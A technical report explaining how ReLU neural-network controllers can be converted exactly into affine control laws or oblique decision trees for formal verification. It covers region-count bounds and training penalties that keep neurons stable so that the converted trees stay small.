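# Training ReLU controllers with few linear regions so that they can be converted exactly

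## How a ReLU controller becomes a set of affine laws or a decision tree

A feedback controller takes the measured state of a system, such as a vehicle's position and velocity, and returns the input to apply next, such as a force. A neural network can serve as the controller, and many such networks use the rectified linear unit (ReLU), max(0, z), which replaces negative numbers with zero. A ReLU network is a piecewise-affine function. It divides the state space into finitely many regions with flat sides, and within each region its output is an affine function of the state, meaning a weighted sum of the state variables plus a constant. One can therefore rewrite the network exactly as a list of regions with one affine law each, or as a decision tree whose leaves hold those laws.

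Converting the controller to a set of affine laws or a decision tree can help with formal verification, which means proving that the controlled system stays safe, or reaches its goal, from every starting state in a given set. It helps only if the number of linear regions is manageable, and even a network of modest size can have far too many. Training can limit the number of regions, but this may make the controller perform worse.

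### The network in the feedback loop

At every time step of the loop, sensors measure the state, the controller computes a control input, and the system moves to a new state. A ReLU controller is a feedforward network that maps the state to the control input. Each hidden neuron takes a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs, adds a constant called the bias, and applies the ReLU to the result, which is called the pre-activation. The last layer usually takes weighted sums only.

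Some of these networks imitate an existing controller. Fabiani and Goulart (2021), in *Reliably-stabilizing piecewise-affine neural network controllers*, start from model predictive control, which chooses each input by solving an optimization problem over a short horizon. For a linear system with a quadratic objective and linear constraints, the resulting law is piecewise affine, and engineers can compute its regions in advance. The number of regions grows quickly. In tests on small masses connected by springs and dampers, adding one control input raised it from 2,235 to 9,161, and for four other configurations the computation had not finished after an hour. Fabiani and Goulart replaced these laws with ReLU networks of at most 73 neurons. Such a network takes little memory to store and little computation to evaluate, but it also has regions, which are generally difficult to list explicitly.

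Other controllers choose from a few possible actions. *Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems* (2020) describes ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance controller for aircraft, which runs one of five ReLU networks at each control step. The chosen network outputs five scores, one per possible manoeuvre. Before the network runs, a pre-processing stage converts Cartesian coordinates into a distance and an angle. The network is piecewise affine in the distance and angle, so its regions have curved edges in the original coordinates. An exact conversion therefore produces laws that are affine in the network's inputs, which are not always the physical state.

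The following small controller is enough to show every step of the conversion. A mass has position p and velocity v, and the controller should bring both to zero. It would like to push with force z = −(p + v), but the motor cannot deliver more than 1 in either direction. The applied force is therefore z clipped to the range from −1 to 1:

u = sat(z) = −1 + ReLU(z + 1) − ReLU(z − 1)

This is a ReLU network with one hidden layer of two neurons, whose pre-activations are 1 − p − v and −1 − p − v. Such clipping is common in practice. For example, Fabiani and Goulart limit every input in their tests to between −1 and 1, and one of their remedies for a network that exceeds its limits is to saturate the output.

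A controller with a smooth nonlinear output function can still be converted exactly into a tree, but the leaves are no longer affine laws. In *Synthesizing Programmatic Policies with Actor-Critic Algorithms and ReLU Networks*, Orfanos and Lelis (2023) train some of their control policies with a hyperbolic tangent at the output and keep that function in the leaves of the converted tree. Each leaf then holds the hyperbolic tangent of an affine law, which is harder for a verifier to handle than the affine law alone.

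### Activation patterns and linear regions

For a given state, each neuron is either on (positive pre-activation) or off (pre-activation zero or below). The list of which neurons are on and which are off is the activation pattern at that state. A linear region is a set of states that share one pattern. With two neurons the example has four conceivable patterns:

| First neuron | Second neuron | States | Control law |
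|---|---|---|---|
| off | off | p + v ≥ 1 | u = −1 |
| on | off | −1 ≤ p + v < 1 | u = −(p + v) |
| on | on | p + v < −1 | u = 1 |
| off | on | none | none |

The last pattern would need p + v to be at least 1 and below −1 at once, so no state produces it.

The network is affine on each region because, once the pattern is known, every ReLU either passes its input unchanged or outputs zero, and both operations are linear. Fabiani and Goulart write the slope of the control law, its local gain, as a product of the layers' weight matrices alternating with diagonal matrices that have a 1 for every neuron that is on and a 0 for every neuron that is off. In the example, both rows of the first weight matrix are (−1, −1), and the output weights are (1, −1). With only the first neuron on, the product is (−1, −1), which gives the law u = −(p + v). With both neurons on, the two contributions cancel,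 so the gain is zero, and the constants add up to u = 1.

Hanin and Rolnick (2019), in *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns*, prove that each of these regions is convex, so the straight line between two states with the same pattern stays inside the region. They call such a region an "activation region" and use "linear region" for something close to what this report calls an affine piece, a largest connected set of states on which the output follows one affine law. An affine piece can join several linear regions in this report's sense and need not be convex.

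A first-layer neuron switches between on and off along a straight line, or along a hyperplane when there are more than two state variables. A deeper neuron's switching surface can bend, but Hanin and Rolnick show that it can do so only where it meets the switching surface of an earlier neuron, so it is straight inside each region of the earlier layers.

Suppose we add to the example a second-layer neuron with pre-activation u + p, where |p| ≤ 2. (An extra first-layer neuron computing ReLU(p + 3), which stays active for all such p, can carry p forward.) Where p + v ≥ 1, the new pre-activation is p − 1, so the neuron switches at p = 1. In the middle band, it is −v, so the neuron switches at v = 0. Where p + v < −1, it is p + 1, so the neuron switches at p = −1. The switching line therefore runs down p = 1 to v = 0, along v = 0 to p = −1, and then down p = −1. This single neuron splits each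 of the three regions in two, with a different inequality in each. If the output layer gives the neuron zero weight, the controller has six linear regions but still only three affine pieces.

### Stable and unstable neurons

Verification concerns a bounded set of states, usually a box with limits on every state variable. A neuron is stable over this set if it is always on or always off, and unstable if it is on for some states and off for others. Stability therefore depends on the set as well as the network.

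On the box where |p| and |v| are at most 2, the sum p + v ranges from −4 to 4. The first pre-activation ranges from −3 to 5 and the second from −5 to 3, so both neurons are unstable and three of the four activation patterns occur. On the smaller box where |p| and |v| are at most 0.4, p + v stays within 0.8 of zero. The first pre-activation then lies between 0.2 and 1.8 and the second between −1.8 and −0.2, so the first neuron is always on and the second is always off. The motor never reaches its limit on this box, and the whole controller is the single law u = −(p + v).

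Checking whether a first-layer neuron is stable on an input box takes one line of arithmetic, because an affine function on a box reaches its minimum and maximum at corners. For deeper neurons, a common shortcut is bound propagation, which computes guaranteed lower and upper bounds on each pre-activation, layer by layer. These bounds can be wider than the true range, so the method may leave a stable neuron undecided, but it never certifies an unstable neuron as stable.

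Over a given state set, a neuron that is always on can be merged into the affine map around it, and one that is always off outputs zero and can be removed. Only unstable neurons, which are on for some states in the set and off for others, can create new regions, so a controller with k unstable neurons has at most 2^k activation patterns over that set.

### Building the tree

In an oblique decision tree, each test is a linear inequality in all the state variables, such as p + v ≥ 1, rather than a threshold on one variable. *Unwrapping All ReLU Networks* (2023) proves that every feedforward ReLU network has an exactly equivalent tree with affine laws at its leaves. For verification, the tree must also be small enough to build. Chang, Dahlin and colleagues (2023) give the most useful procedure for this in *Exact and Cost-Effective Automated Transformation of Neural Network Controllers to Decision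 Tree*. They designed it for controllers that pick one of several actions, but its main part also works for continuous outputs.

Each node of the tree stands for a cell, the set of states that satisfy all the inequalities on the path from the root. The root's cell is the whole state set. (Chang and colleagues start from the whole space; starting from a box instead only removes branches.) At each node the procedure goes through the neurons in order, first layer first, and does the following.

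1. Write the neuron's pre-activation as an affine function of the state. This is possible once every neuron in the earlier layers is known to be on or off throughout the cell.
2. Test whether the cell contains a state where the pre-activation is positive and a state where it is zero or negative. The cell is a list of linear inequalities, so both tests are linear programs, a type of optimization problem that standard software solves quickly.
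3. If both signs are possible, split the cell along the surface where the pre-activation is zero, and treat the two halves as new nodes.
4. If only one sign is possible, record the neuron as on or off for this cell and move to the next one.

When no neuron can split the cell, the node becomes a leaf and stores the affine law.

Orfanos and Lelis explain the first step in the most detail. For each neuron, their procedure stores the weights and bias in terms of the original state. If a neuron is off, the procedure replaces that neuron's row with zeros. For the next layer, it multiplies that layer's weights by the stored rows and adds that layer's bias. In their example, three hidden neurons feed one output with weights −2.0, −2.4 and 1.2 and bias 1.4. For the state (0.5, −0.5), only the third neuron is on, and its pre-activation is x₁ − 0.1x₂ + 1.2. The output is therefore 1.2x₁ − 0.12x₂ + 2.84,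 which equals 3.5 at that state, matching the network's output.

On the large box, the saturated controller becomes a tree with two tests and three leaves. The first pre-activation, 1 − p − v, takes both signs (−3 at the corner (2, 2) and 1 at the origin), so the root splits on whether p + v ≥ 1. Where that holds, the first neuron is off. The second pre-activation, −1 − p − v, is then at most −2, so the second neuron is off too and the leaf stores u = −1. Where p + v < 1, the second pre-activation takes both signs (−1 at the origin and 3 at the corner (−2, −2)), so this branch splits again on whether p + v ≥ −1. The leaf is u = −(p + v) if so and u = 1 otherwise.

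The second neuron is unstable on the box but stable on one of the two cells that the first split creates. Chang and colleagues account for this by defining a neuron's output separately for each cell. The output is the pre-activation if the neuron is always on in that cell, zero if it is always off, and undefined if its state is not yet decided. Later layers cannot be evaluated until a split resolves the undefined output. On the small box, every pre-activation keeps one sign at the root, so the tree is a single leaf.

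Induction over the layers proves that the tree equals the network. First-layer pre-activations are affine in the state by definition. If all outputs of one layer are affine on a cell, the weighted sums that enter the next layer are affine too. The path through the tree determines whether each ReLU passes its sum or returns zero, so the next layer's outputs are also affine on the cell that the path defines. Every state falls into exactly one leaf, so the outputs agree everywhere, up to rounding on a computer. Monke, Fresz and colleagues (2025), in *Efficiently Transforming Neural Networks into Decision Trees*, report that their converted trees match the outputs of the original classification and regression networks to machine precision.

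### Splitting on every neuron

*Neural Networks are Decision Trees* (Aytekin, 2022) describes a simpler conversion that skips the feasibility tests and splits on every neuron in every branch. Each neuron adds a level that doubles the number of branches, so a network with 64 neurons in its first layer gets at least 2^64 branches. The saturated controller would get four leaves, one of which no input can reach because its conditions, p + v ≥ 1 and p + v < −1, contradict each other.

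The result is still exact because no state reaches the contradictory leaf, but larger networks produce more such leaves. Aytekin trained a small regression network, not a controller, to reproduce y = x² from 5,000 points between −2.5 and 2.5. Its four hidden neurons used the leaky ReLU, which multiplies negative values by a small factor (here 0.3) instead of setting them to zero. The naive tree had 16 leaves. One branch tested whether x < 0.32 after establishing that x < −1.16. Removing such redundant tests left 5 leaves and did not change the function. Chang and colleagues' method never creates such branches. For controllers trained on two standard simulated tasks, they compared their trees with an estimate of the naive count and found that the percentage saved rose with the number of layers. Every conversion took less than 60 seconds.

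Another way to avoid the explosion is to build branches only for the activation patterns that occur in the training data, which Monke and colleagues find by running the data through the network. On classifiers for three small tabular data sets, running time grew roughly as the number of hidden neurons to the power 1.3 to 1.5, compared with a power of about 19 for an earlier exact algorithm. The tree matches the network on every pattern in the data, and branches can be added when new patterns turn up. But it does not cover states whose patterns never occurred in the data, so it is less suitable for verification.

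A safety proof must cover those states. If every training run of the saturated controller started with p positive and settled before p + v fell below −1, a tree built from the data would have no leaf for u = 1, although the network applies that law over part of the box. When Aytekin converted a small classifier for two half-moon shapes, some leaves likewise contained no training points. He suggests pruning such leaves where the application permits it, but closed-loop verification would require a separate proof that the system never enters them. Orfanos and Lelis also offer a version of their method that drops branches the policy never visits while running, which they present as an approximation.

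### Controllers that choose among actions

When the network outputs one score per action and the controller applies the action with the highest score (the argmax), the affine laws are only an intermediate result, because different actions can still have the highest score in different parts of one linear region. The three rules of Chang and colleagues cover this case. Rule 1 splits a cell of the tree on the first hidden neuron that can take both signs there. If no hidden neuron can, but two actions can each have the highest score somewhere in the cell, Rule 2 splits it along the surface where their scores are equal. Otherwise, one action has the highest score throughout the cell, and Rule 3 makes the node a leaf that holds this action.

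The worked example has two state variables, x₀ and x₁, one hidden neuron and three scores: 0.001, 0 and ReLU(x₁). Rule 1 splits the root at x₁ = 0. Where x₁ ≤ 0, the scores are 0.001, 0 and 0, so the first action has the highest score and Rule 3 makes a leaf. Where x₁ > 0, the third score equals x₁ and exceeds the first once x₁ passes 0.001, so Rule 2 splits there. The tree therefore has three leaves, which hold the first action, the first action again, and the third. The two leaves with the first action are neighbours, but they stay separate because no rule merges cells with the same action.

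In the same example, the tree gives a verifier a simpler logical formula than the network does. Chang and colleagues need an extra variable to describe the network's hidden neuron, and conditions that force this variable to equal either zero or x₁. Their formula for the tree relates the action directly to x₁ through the threshold 0.001. They call their trees "soft" because each test passes its value through a sigmoid, a smooth S-shaped function, and compares the result with 0.5. The sigmoid exceeds 0.5 exactly when its input is positive, so every state follows a single path, as in an ordinary oblique tree.

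### Conversion keeps the complexity that training produced

The feasibility tests remove only the branches that no state can reach. If a trained neuron switches on and off within the state set, the tree has to represent the switch, even where it barely affects the control input. The tree can be much larger than the network. Jaakkola and Lee's *Locally Constant Networks* studies networks built from the derivatives of ReLU networks and shows that M neurons are enough to encode an oblique tree with 2^M leaves. Getting a small tree therefore requires either approximating after training or training a simpler network.

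Simplifying a controller after conversion gives up exactness. Orfanos and Lelis trained a policy with a single hidden neuron for the mountain-car task, in which an underpowered car must rock back and forth to climb out of a valley. The exact conversion has one test and two affine laws. Because velocity dominates the other terms, they shortened it by hand to a rule that accelerates left when the car is moving left, and right otherwise. The average reward fell from 92.8 to 92.2, still above the 90 that counts as solving the task. But the short rule is a different function from the network, so a proof about one would not carry over to the other.

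Simplifying during training avoids this problem, because the simplified network is the one that runs the system. The tree must equal that network at every state in the state set, but the network need not equal an earlier version of itself or the controller it imitates, as long as it controls the system well enough. Fabiani and Goulart, for example, compute the largest gap between the network and the predictive controller, check it against a bound that guarantees stability, and retrain with more data or more neurons if the check fails. The bounds are sufficient but not necessary. In two of six test configurations, the network missed the condition on how sharply the gap may vary, yet its closed-loop cost was almost identical to that of the original controller. Each retraining produces a new function, so the checks and any conversion into a tree have to run again. After conversion, Chang and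 colleagues verify the tree but run the system with the network itself.

Retraining the saturated controller to have fewer regions can change its behavior. Suppose retraining divides its first-layer weights by five, so that z = −0.2(p + v). On the large box, z then stays within 0.8 of zero, both neurons are stable, and the three laws become one, u = −0.2(p + v). The conversion is still exact, and the tree is a single leaf. But at p = 1, v = 0, the new controller pushes the mass with a force of 0.2 instead of the old controller's full force of 1.

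## Which counts determine the size of the converted controller

Dividing the saturated controller's weights by five reduced its tree from three leaves to one. Papers on larger networks report such reductions in unstable neurons, linear regions, affine pieces or tree leaves. A training method can lower one of these counts and leave another unchanged. The size of the converted tree is its number of leaves, so the other three counts matter only as far as they limit or predict that number.

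### How the four counts relate

The table gives all four counts for some small controllers. The first three controllers act on the box where p and v lie between −2 and 2.

| Controller | Unstable neurons | Linear regions | Affine pieces | Tree leaves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saturated controller | 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Saturated controller plus a second-layer neuron with zero output weight | 3 | 6 | 3 | 6 |
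| u = max(0, p, v) | 2 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Three-score example of Chang and colleagues | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 |

For a controller with continuous outputs, the tree procedure makes exactly one leaf per linear region. No neuron switches inside a leaf, and any two leaves lie on opposite sides of a boundary where some neuron switches, so each leaf has its own activation pattern. A tree with T leaves has T − 1 tests. The last controller in the table has more leaves than linear regions because its tree also splits where two actions have equal scores.

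The number of affine pieces is only a lower bound on the number of leaves. The controller u = max(0, p, v) has three pieces, with the laws 0, p and v. A network can compute it with the first-layer neurons ReLU(p − v) and ReLU(v + 3) and one second-layer neuron that takes their sum minus 3. No tree with three leaves can represent this function. The borders between the pieces are half-lines that meet at the origin, so every straight cut through the box passes through the interior of at least one piece. The tree's first test therefore splits at least one piece, and the tree needs at least four leaves.

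A controller with few laws always has a fairly short description. *On the Number of Regions of Piecewise Linear Neural Networks* (Goujon, Etemadi and Unser, 2023) shows that a function with r different affine laws needs no more convex cells than r(r − 1)/2 hyperplanes can form. This is because two different laws can agree only on a hyperplane, so the function can switch between them only there. Three laws in two state variables give three lines and at most seven cells, however many neurons the network has. But the tree procedure splits on neurons and does not look for this description, and it gives the second controller in the table six leaves for three laws.

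Most networks have nearly as many affine pieces as linear regions, because most linear regions have their own gradient, as Hanin and Rolnick prove for all but exceptional weight settings. One exception occurs when a whole layer is off over part of the input space, which joins many regions into one piece. Training that deliberately switches neurons off could produce more of these exceptions than ordinary training does.

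*The Computational Complexity of Counting Linear Regions in ReLU Neural Networks* (Stargalla, Hertrich and Reichman, 2025) identifies six definitions of a region in the literature and shows that they can give different counts for the same network. One of its examples has two inputs and six hidden neurons and computes max(−y, min(0, −x)). This network has seven activation patterns, but two occur only on half-lines, so only five regions have nonzero area. The function has three affine pieces, but one is not convex, so describing the function with convex cells takes four. Chang and colleagues' procedure would also create leaves for the two half-lines, because its feasibility tests do not check a cell's size.

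A controller with k unstable neurons has at most 2^k linear regions, but k alone gives little information about the minimum. If all k neurons switch along the same hyperplane, there are only two regions. If they are in one layer and switch along k different hyperplanes inside the state set, there are at least k + 1, because each hyperplane splits at least one region that the others leave whole.

### The limit for one hidden layer

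The limit of 2^k is usually far too high for a controller with few state variables. In a network with one hidden layer, each unstable neuron switches along one hyperplane, and k hyperplanes divide a space of d dimensions into at most

B(k, d) = C(k, 0) + C(k, 1) + … + C(k, d)

regions, where C(k, i) is the number of ways to choose i items out of k. In the plane the reason is easy to see. A new line crosses each of the k − 1 earlier lines at most once, so they divide it into at most k pieces, and each piece splits one existing region in two. The first line therefore adds one region, the next adds up to two, and so on, which gives 1 + (1 + 2 + … + k). For 32 lines this is 529.

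| Unstable neurons k | B(k, 2) | B(k, 4) | 2^k |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 37 | 163 | 256 |
| 16 | 137 | 2,517 | 65,536 |
| 32 | 529 | 41,449 | 4,294,967,296 |

Reducing the number of unstable neurons, k, from 32 to 8 lowers the limit by a factor of about 14 when the number of state variables, d, is two, and by about 254 when it is four. When k is no larger than d, the sum equals 2^k, so the formula gives no improvement over a limit of 2^k.

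Hyperplanes divide the whole space into the maximum number of regions when they are in general position. In the plane, this means that no two lines are parallel and no three meet in a point. The saturated controller has three regions instead of B(2, 2) = 4 because its two switching lines are parallel. Randomly chosen hyperplanes are almost always in general position, so, as Hanin and Rolnick point out, the number of regions of a random network with one hidden layer depends only on the number of neurons and inputs.

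Training that leaves the hyperplanes in general position therefore cannot change the total number of regions, only how many of them meet the state set. Hanin and Rolnick also show that multiplying all biases by a constant c stretches the partition by c without changing the number of regions. Stretching it far enough pushes every switching surface that does not pass through the origin out of a fixed box. Training can thus help conversion over a bounded state set even when it does not change the number of regions in the whole space.

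### Several hidden layers

With more layers, the limits for each layer multiply. Suppose k₁ neurons in the first layer and k₂ in the second are unstable over the state set. The first layer forms at most B(k₁, d) regions. Inside each region, the second layer's pre-activations are affine, so its unstable neurons cut the region along hyperplanes into at most B(k₂, d) parts. The controller then has at most B(k₁, d) · B(k₂, d) linear regions, and each further layer multiplies this limit by another factor.

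Splitting the same neurons over two layers raises the limit on the number of linear regions. One layer of 32 unstable neurons allows up to 529 regions for two state variables and 41,449 for four. Two layers of 16 allow up to 137² = 18,769 regions for two state variables and 2,517² = 6,335,289 for four.

Goujon and colleagues state the product for full layer widths and refine it for narrow layers. If an earlier layer has fewer neurons than there are state variables, its width replaces d in the factors for all later layers, because the later neurons receive only that many independent quantities. For four state variables, a layer of 2 neurons followed by a layer of 30 allows at most 4 · 466 = 1,864 regions. In the reverse order, the limit is 31,931 · 4 = 127,724. Tighter bounds exist for ReLU networks, since neurons that are off further reduce the number of independent quantities.

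Chang and colleagues use a bound of the same type to limit the size of their trees. For d state variables, m actions and H hidden layers of width n, the number of nodes is at most of the order of

2^m · (n^d / d!)^H

The factor 2^m allows for the splits between actions. For a fixed number of state variables, actions and layers, the tree grows polynomially with the width, whereas the worst-case size of earlier exact conversions grew exponentially. The exponent is d · H, so with two hidden layers, doubling the width multiplies the bound by 16 for two state variables and by 256 for four. In the paper's experiments, trees for balancing a pole on a cart, which has four state variables, grew faster than trees for the mountain-car task, which has two. The product of the B(k, d) terms can be used to certify the size of a particular tree, but this bound cannot, because it leaves out constant factors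 and describes only growth.

### Typical counts are far below the worst case

The number of linear regions in a deep network can grow nearly exponentially with the number of neurons, but only with very particular weights. *Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep Networks* (Hanin and Rolnick, 2019) discusses a known construction in which 3n + 4 neurons produce a sawtooth with 2^n teeth. With n = 10, that is 1,024 teeth from 34 neurons, while a single layer of 34 neurons can divide a line into at most 35 intervals. Adding random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to the weights and biases destroys most of the teeth.

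A neuron produces many regions only if it switches on and off repeatedly as the input moves. Its pre-activation must cross zero each time, which takes steep slopes or careful coordination with earlier layers, and random weights rarely provide either. In their paper on activation patterns, Hanin and Rolnick prove that for random weights, N neurons and d inputs, the average number of regions per unit volume of a large enough cube is at most (T·N)^d / d!. The constant T depends on how steep the pre-activations are and how tightly the biases cluster, and the number of layers does not appear in the formula. For the whole space, they expect roughly N^d / d! regions, about as many as one layer with the same number of neurons would have.

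Their theorem does not guarantee that T stays small during training, so they tested whether it does on classifiers. One network had two inputs and three layers of 32 neurons, and was trained to memorize random labels for random points, a task that should favor many regions. The formula predicts 96² / 2 = 4,608 regions at the start of training, and the counts matched. The number rose over 2,000 epochs, but never by more than a small constant factor. The product bound for this network is 529³, or about 148 million.

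Counts along straight lines agree with this result. For image classifiers with 784 inputs, Hanin and Rolnick found that a line through the input space crosses about as many regions as the network has neurons. The number fell slightly early in training and then recovered. *The Evolution of the Interplay Between Input Distributions and Linear Regions* (2023) reports very similar results for three-layer networks with 16, 32 or 64 neurons per layer, each trained ten times.

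These results make depth much less of a concern, but the number of state variables remains in the exponent. For 96 neurons, the typical number of regions, N^d / d!, is 4,608 with two state variables and about 3.5 million with four. An ordinary network of this size would be hard to convert even for a simple system like a cart and pole, which has four state variables, unless most of the network's regions lie outside the state set.

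### Region counts in reinforcement-learning policies

In *Understanding the Evolution of Linear Regions in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Cohan, Rolnick and colleagues (2022) trained controllers for four simulated robots (HalfCheetah, Walker, Ant and Swimmer) with proximal policy optimization, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm. They used 18 network shapes, with 32 to 192 neurons in one to four hidden layers, and trained each with five random seeds for two million time steps. For every trajectory, they counted how often the state passed from one linear region to another, then divided the count by the trajectory's length and the number of neurons to get a density.

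They expected training to add regions where the policy spends its time, to allow finer control. Along a fixed trajectory of the finished HalfCheetah policy, the number of region crossings rose moderately, by about 50% over training. The density of crossings was similar for all network shapes, to within about 30%. Along the trajectories that the policy followed at each stage of training, the density fell, because the length of the trajectories grew faster than their number of crossings. On random lines through the origin, the count stayed close to the number of neurons throughout training.

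Deeper policies had somewhat denser regions, but the effect was small. The survey *When Deep Learning Meets Polyhedral Theory* (2023) notes that some of Hanin and Rolnick's results on classifiers suggest the opposite, with slightly more regions in shallow networks.

Cohan and colleagues also trained HalfCheetah policies to imitate the finished ones, with settings chosen to reach similar rewards. The imitating policies had much lower densities, which did not rise during training. Controllers that imitate an existing control law might benefit in the same way, but the two groups of policies also started from different kinds of random weights, which may explain part of the difference.

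The converted controller has to cover every linear region in the state set, so its size depends on how many regions the set contains, not on their density along a trajectory. For HalfCheetah, which has 17 inputs, a policy with a single layer of 32 neurons is among the smallest in the study. It has about 3.0 billion regions over the whole input space if its hyperplanes are in general position, and a trajectory passes through very few of them. The measurements still show that ordinary reinforcement learning neither multiplies the regions nor removes them, so a small count has to come from a smaller network or from a training method designed to produce it.

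### Counting the regions of a trained controller

To count regions exactly in two dimensions, Hanin and Rolnick add the neurons one at a time, from first layer to last, and keep a list of the current regions with their corners. A neuron splits a region if its pre-activation is positive at one corner and negative at another. The tree procedure does the same with linear programs instead of corners. Other programs start in one region and move to its neighbours, or use a mixed-integer linear program to count the regions in a bounded set. A method that lists the regions needs at least one step for each, so it is fast exactly when the conversion is small. A developer whose limit is 1,000 leaves can stop the enumeration at the 1,001st.

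Sampling the network at many states and counting the distinct activation patterns takes less computation than counting the regions exactly. Every pattern found is real, so the count may be too low but never too high, and the error grows with the number of state variables. Cohan and colleagues used a grid of 300 by 300 points to picture a toy problem with two state variables. The same spacing with four state variables would take 8.1 billion points. For their pictures of HalfCheetah policies, they computed the exact boundaries instead, because a grid would miss small regions, which are common in high dimensions. If a region fills one millionth of the state set, 100,000 random samples have about a 90% chance of missing it.

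Sampling and bound propagation together can bracket the true number of linear regions. Sampling can miss activation patterns, so the number it finds is a lower limit. The neurons that bound propagation leaves undecided include every unstable one, so putting their count into the B(k, d) formula gives an upper limit. For example, if bound propagation leaves 8 neurons undecided in a one-layer controller with four state variables, and sampling finds 90 patterns, the controller has between 90 and 163 linear regions.

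Stargalla and colleagues prove that counting linear regions exactly is #P-hard under all six definitions, even with one hidden layer. An algorithm that was fast for every network would therefore also solve a large class of counting problems that researchers believe to be intractable, such as counting the solutions of a logical formula. For affine pieces and convex cells, though not for activation patterns, even a rough approximation is NP-hard for networks with two or more hidden layers.

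The proof for two layers turns a logical formula into a network whose output is zero everywhere if the formula has no solution, and positive near each solution if it has one. Deciding whether the network has more than one affine piece is therefore equivalent to deciding whether the formula has a solution. With one hidden layer, the same question takes polynomial time. Stargalla and colleagues also construct networks whose regions are relatively few but still hard to count.

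These results concern the worst case as networks and input dimensions grow. Enumerating all activation patterns takes time exponential only in the number of neurons, so it remains feasible for a controller with few unstable neurons.

### Training needs a substitute for the count

Even if the exact number of regions were fast to compute, it could not guide gradient-based training on its own. The count is an integer that usually stays the same when the weights change slightly, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere. For example, the saturated controller with an adjustable gain s has z = −s(p + v), which ranges from −4s to 4s on the box where p and v lie between −2 and 2. The controller has three linear regions on this box when s is above 0.25 and one when s is below 0.25. At s = 1, the gradient of the count is zero, so it does not indicate that lowering the gain would help.

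Training can add a differentiable substitute for the region count to the loss, along with the usual measure of control performance. One substitute is the amount by which the pre-activations z + 1 and z − 1 extend past zero. For both, this amount is 4s − 1, which shrinks steadily as s falls. Other substitutes use the difference between activation patterns at nearby states.

A small value of the substitute does not guarantee a small tree. At s = 0.26, the overshoot is only 0.04, but the controller still has three regions and the tree has three leaves, as it did at s = 1. Two of the regions are triangles in opposite corners of the box, each covering about 0.07% of the box's area. A sample of 1,000 random states has a 48% chance of missing a given triangle, whereas an exact enumeration finds both.

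## Regularizers that keep neurons stable

Only unstable neurons can create linear regions, so training can limit the number of regions by favoring stable ones. At each training step, the program computes a lower bound L and an upper bound U on every pre-activation. If L is below 0 and U is above 0, the neuron may be unstable, and the program adds a penalty to the loss:

total loss = task loss + λ · penalty

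The task loss measures how well the network performs its task, for example how closely a controller imitates an expert. The weight λ sets how much task performance can be traded for stability during training.

### Bounds that training can differentiate

The bounds usually come from interval arithmetic. Suppose the k-th input of a layer lies between lₖ and uₖ, and a neuron multiplies it by the weight wₖ and adds the bias b to the sum. The pre-activation is smallest when every input with a positive weight is at its lower limit and every input with a negative weight is at its upper limit. With w⁺ = max(w, 0) and w⁻ = min(w, 0), the bounds are

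L = b + Σ (wₖ⁺ · lₖ + wₖ⁻ · uₖ)

U = b + Σ (wₖ⁺ · uₖ + wₖ⁻ · lₖ)

After the ReLU, the neuron's output lies between max(L, 0) and max(U, 0). These bounds are the input limits for the next layer, where the same step repeats.

The saturated controller's first neuron has pre-activation 1 − p − v. On the box where |p| and |v| are at most 2, the formulas give L = 1 − 2 − 2 = −3 and U = 1 + 2 + 2 = 5.

Tsay (2026), in *Relaxation-Informed Training of Neural Network Surrogate Models*, points out that the formulas for the bounds contain only weighted sums and maxima with zero, like the network. Standard software can therefore differentiate the bounds as it does the network, with one extra forward pass per training step. For the first neuron, L equals 2w₁ + 2w₂ + b as long as both weights are negative. If the penalty is −L, a gradient step of size 0.1 raises the bias from 1 to 1.1 and each weight from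 −1 to −0.8. The lower bound then rises from −3 to −2.1, and further steps would make the neuron always on.

Interval arithmetic is exact in the first layer but not in deeper ones, because it treats the inputs of a layer as independent. The outputs of the controller's two neurons lie between 0 and 5 and between 0 and 3, so the computed interval for the control input u = −1 + ReLU(z + 1) − ReLU(z − 1) is −4 to 4, while the true range is −1 to 1. If a second-layer neuron had the pre-activation u + p + 3, its true range would be 1 to 5, but the computed range would be −3 to 9, so the penalty would act on a neuron that is always on.

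*Training for Faster Adversarial Robustness Verification via Inducing ReLU Stability* (Xiao, Tjeng and colleagues, 2018) reports the same error in image classifiers. In one three-layer network, interval arithmetic overestimated the number of unstable neurons by 0.9% in the second layer and 128.5% in the third. Substituting the affine formula for every neuron known to be always on lets terms cancel, which reduced the third-layer error to 29.4%. For example, if x lies between 0 and 1, the neurons x + 2 and −x + 2 are both always on. Plain interval arithmetic puts their sum between 3 and 5, while substituting the formulas shows that it is exactly 4.

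Bounds loosen quickly in wide, deep networks. Shi, Wang and colleagues (2021) calculate in *Fast Certified Robust Training with Short Warmup* that, with a common weight initialization, the average interval width is multiplied by √n/4 at each layer, where n is the number of inputs to the layer. A layer in one of their image classifiers has 32,768 inputs, which gives a factor of 45. The factor is 2 for 64 inputs and 1 for 16, so bounds loosen much less in a controller with narrow layers at the start of training. Training on interval bounds also tightens them, according to *Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation* (2023).

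More precise bounds are not necessarily better for training. In *Training for Verification*, Xu, Mozumder and colleagues (2024) compared stability methods on image classifiers. The most precise bounds they tried made training more than five times slower when combined with one of the penalties. The best results came from plain intervals, intervals that track symbolic terms, and even ranges observed on the training samples. Precise bounds can also make the loss surface discontinuous, which makes gradient descent work poorly. As a practical compromise, developers can train with interval bounds, then use linear programs to compute exact bounds afterwards if they need to know which neurons are really stable.

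### Two penalties for unstable neurons

Xiao and colleagues wanted to reward neurons whose bounds have the same sign. The product sign(L) · sign(U) would identify them, but its gradient is zero almost everywhere. They therefore used a smooth substitute, the ReLU stability loss or RS loss, which they add up over all neurons:

RS loss = −tanh(1 + L · U)

It is close to −1 when L and U are far from zero on the same side and close to 1 when they are far from zero on opposite sides. Tsay's alternative is the distance to stability:

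distance = min([−L]⁺, [U]⁺), where [x]⁺ = max(x, 0)

Tsay computes the smallest shift of each hidden neuron's pre-activation that would make the neuron always on or always off, and averages these shifts over all hidden neurons. The shift is zero for a stable neuron.

The first neuron of the saturated controller, with L = −3 and U = 5, shows the difference between the RS loss and the distance. The RS loss is −tanh(−14), which differs from 1 by about one part in a trillion. Its derivative with respect to L is about 10⁻¹¹ in size, so a gradient step barely moves the neuron. In the single-precision arithmetic common in training, tanh(−14) rounds to −1 and the computed gradient is exactly zero. The distance is 3, and it falls by 1 for each unit that L rises toward zero, however far L is from zero.

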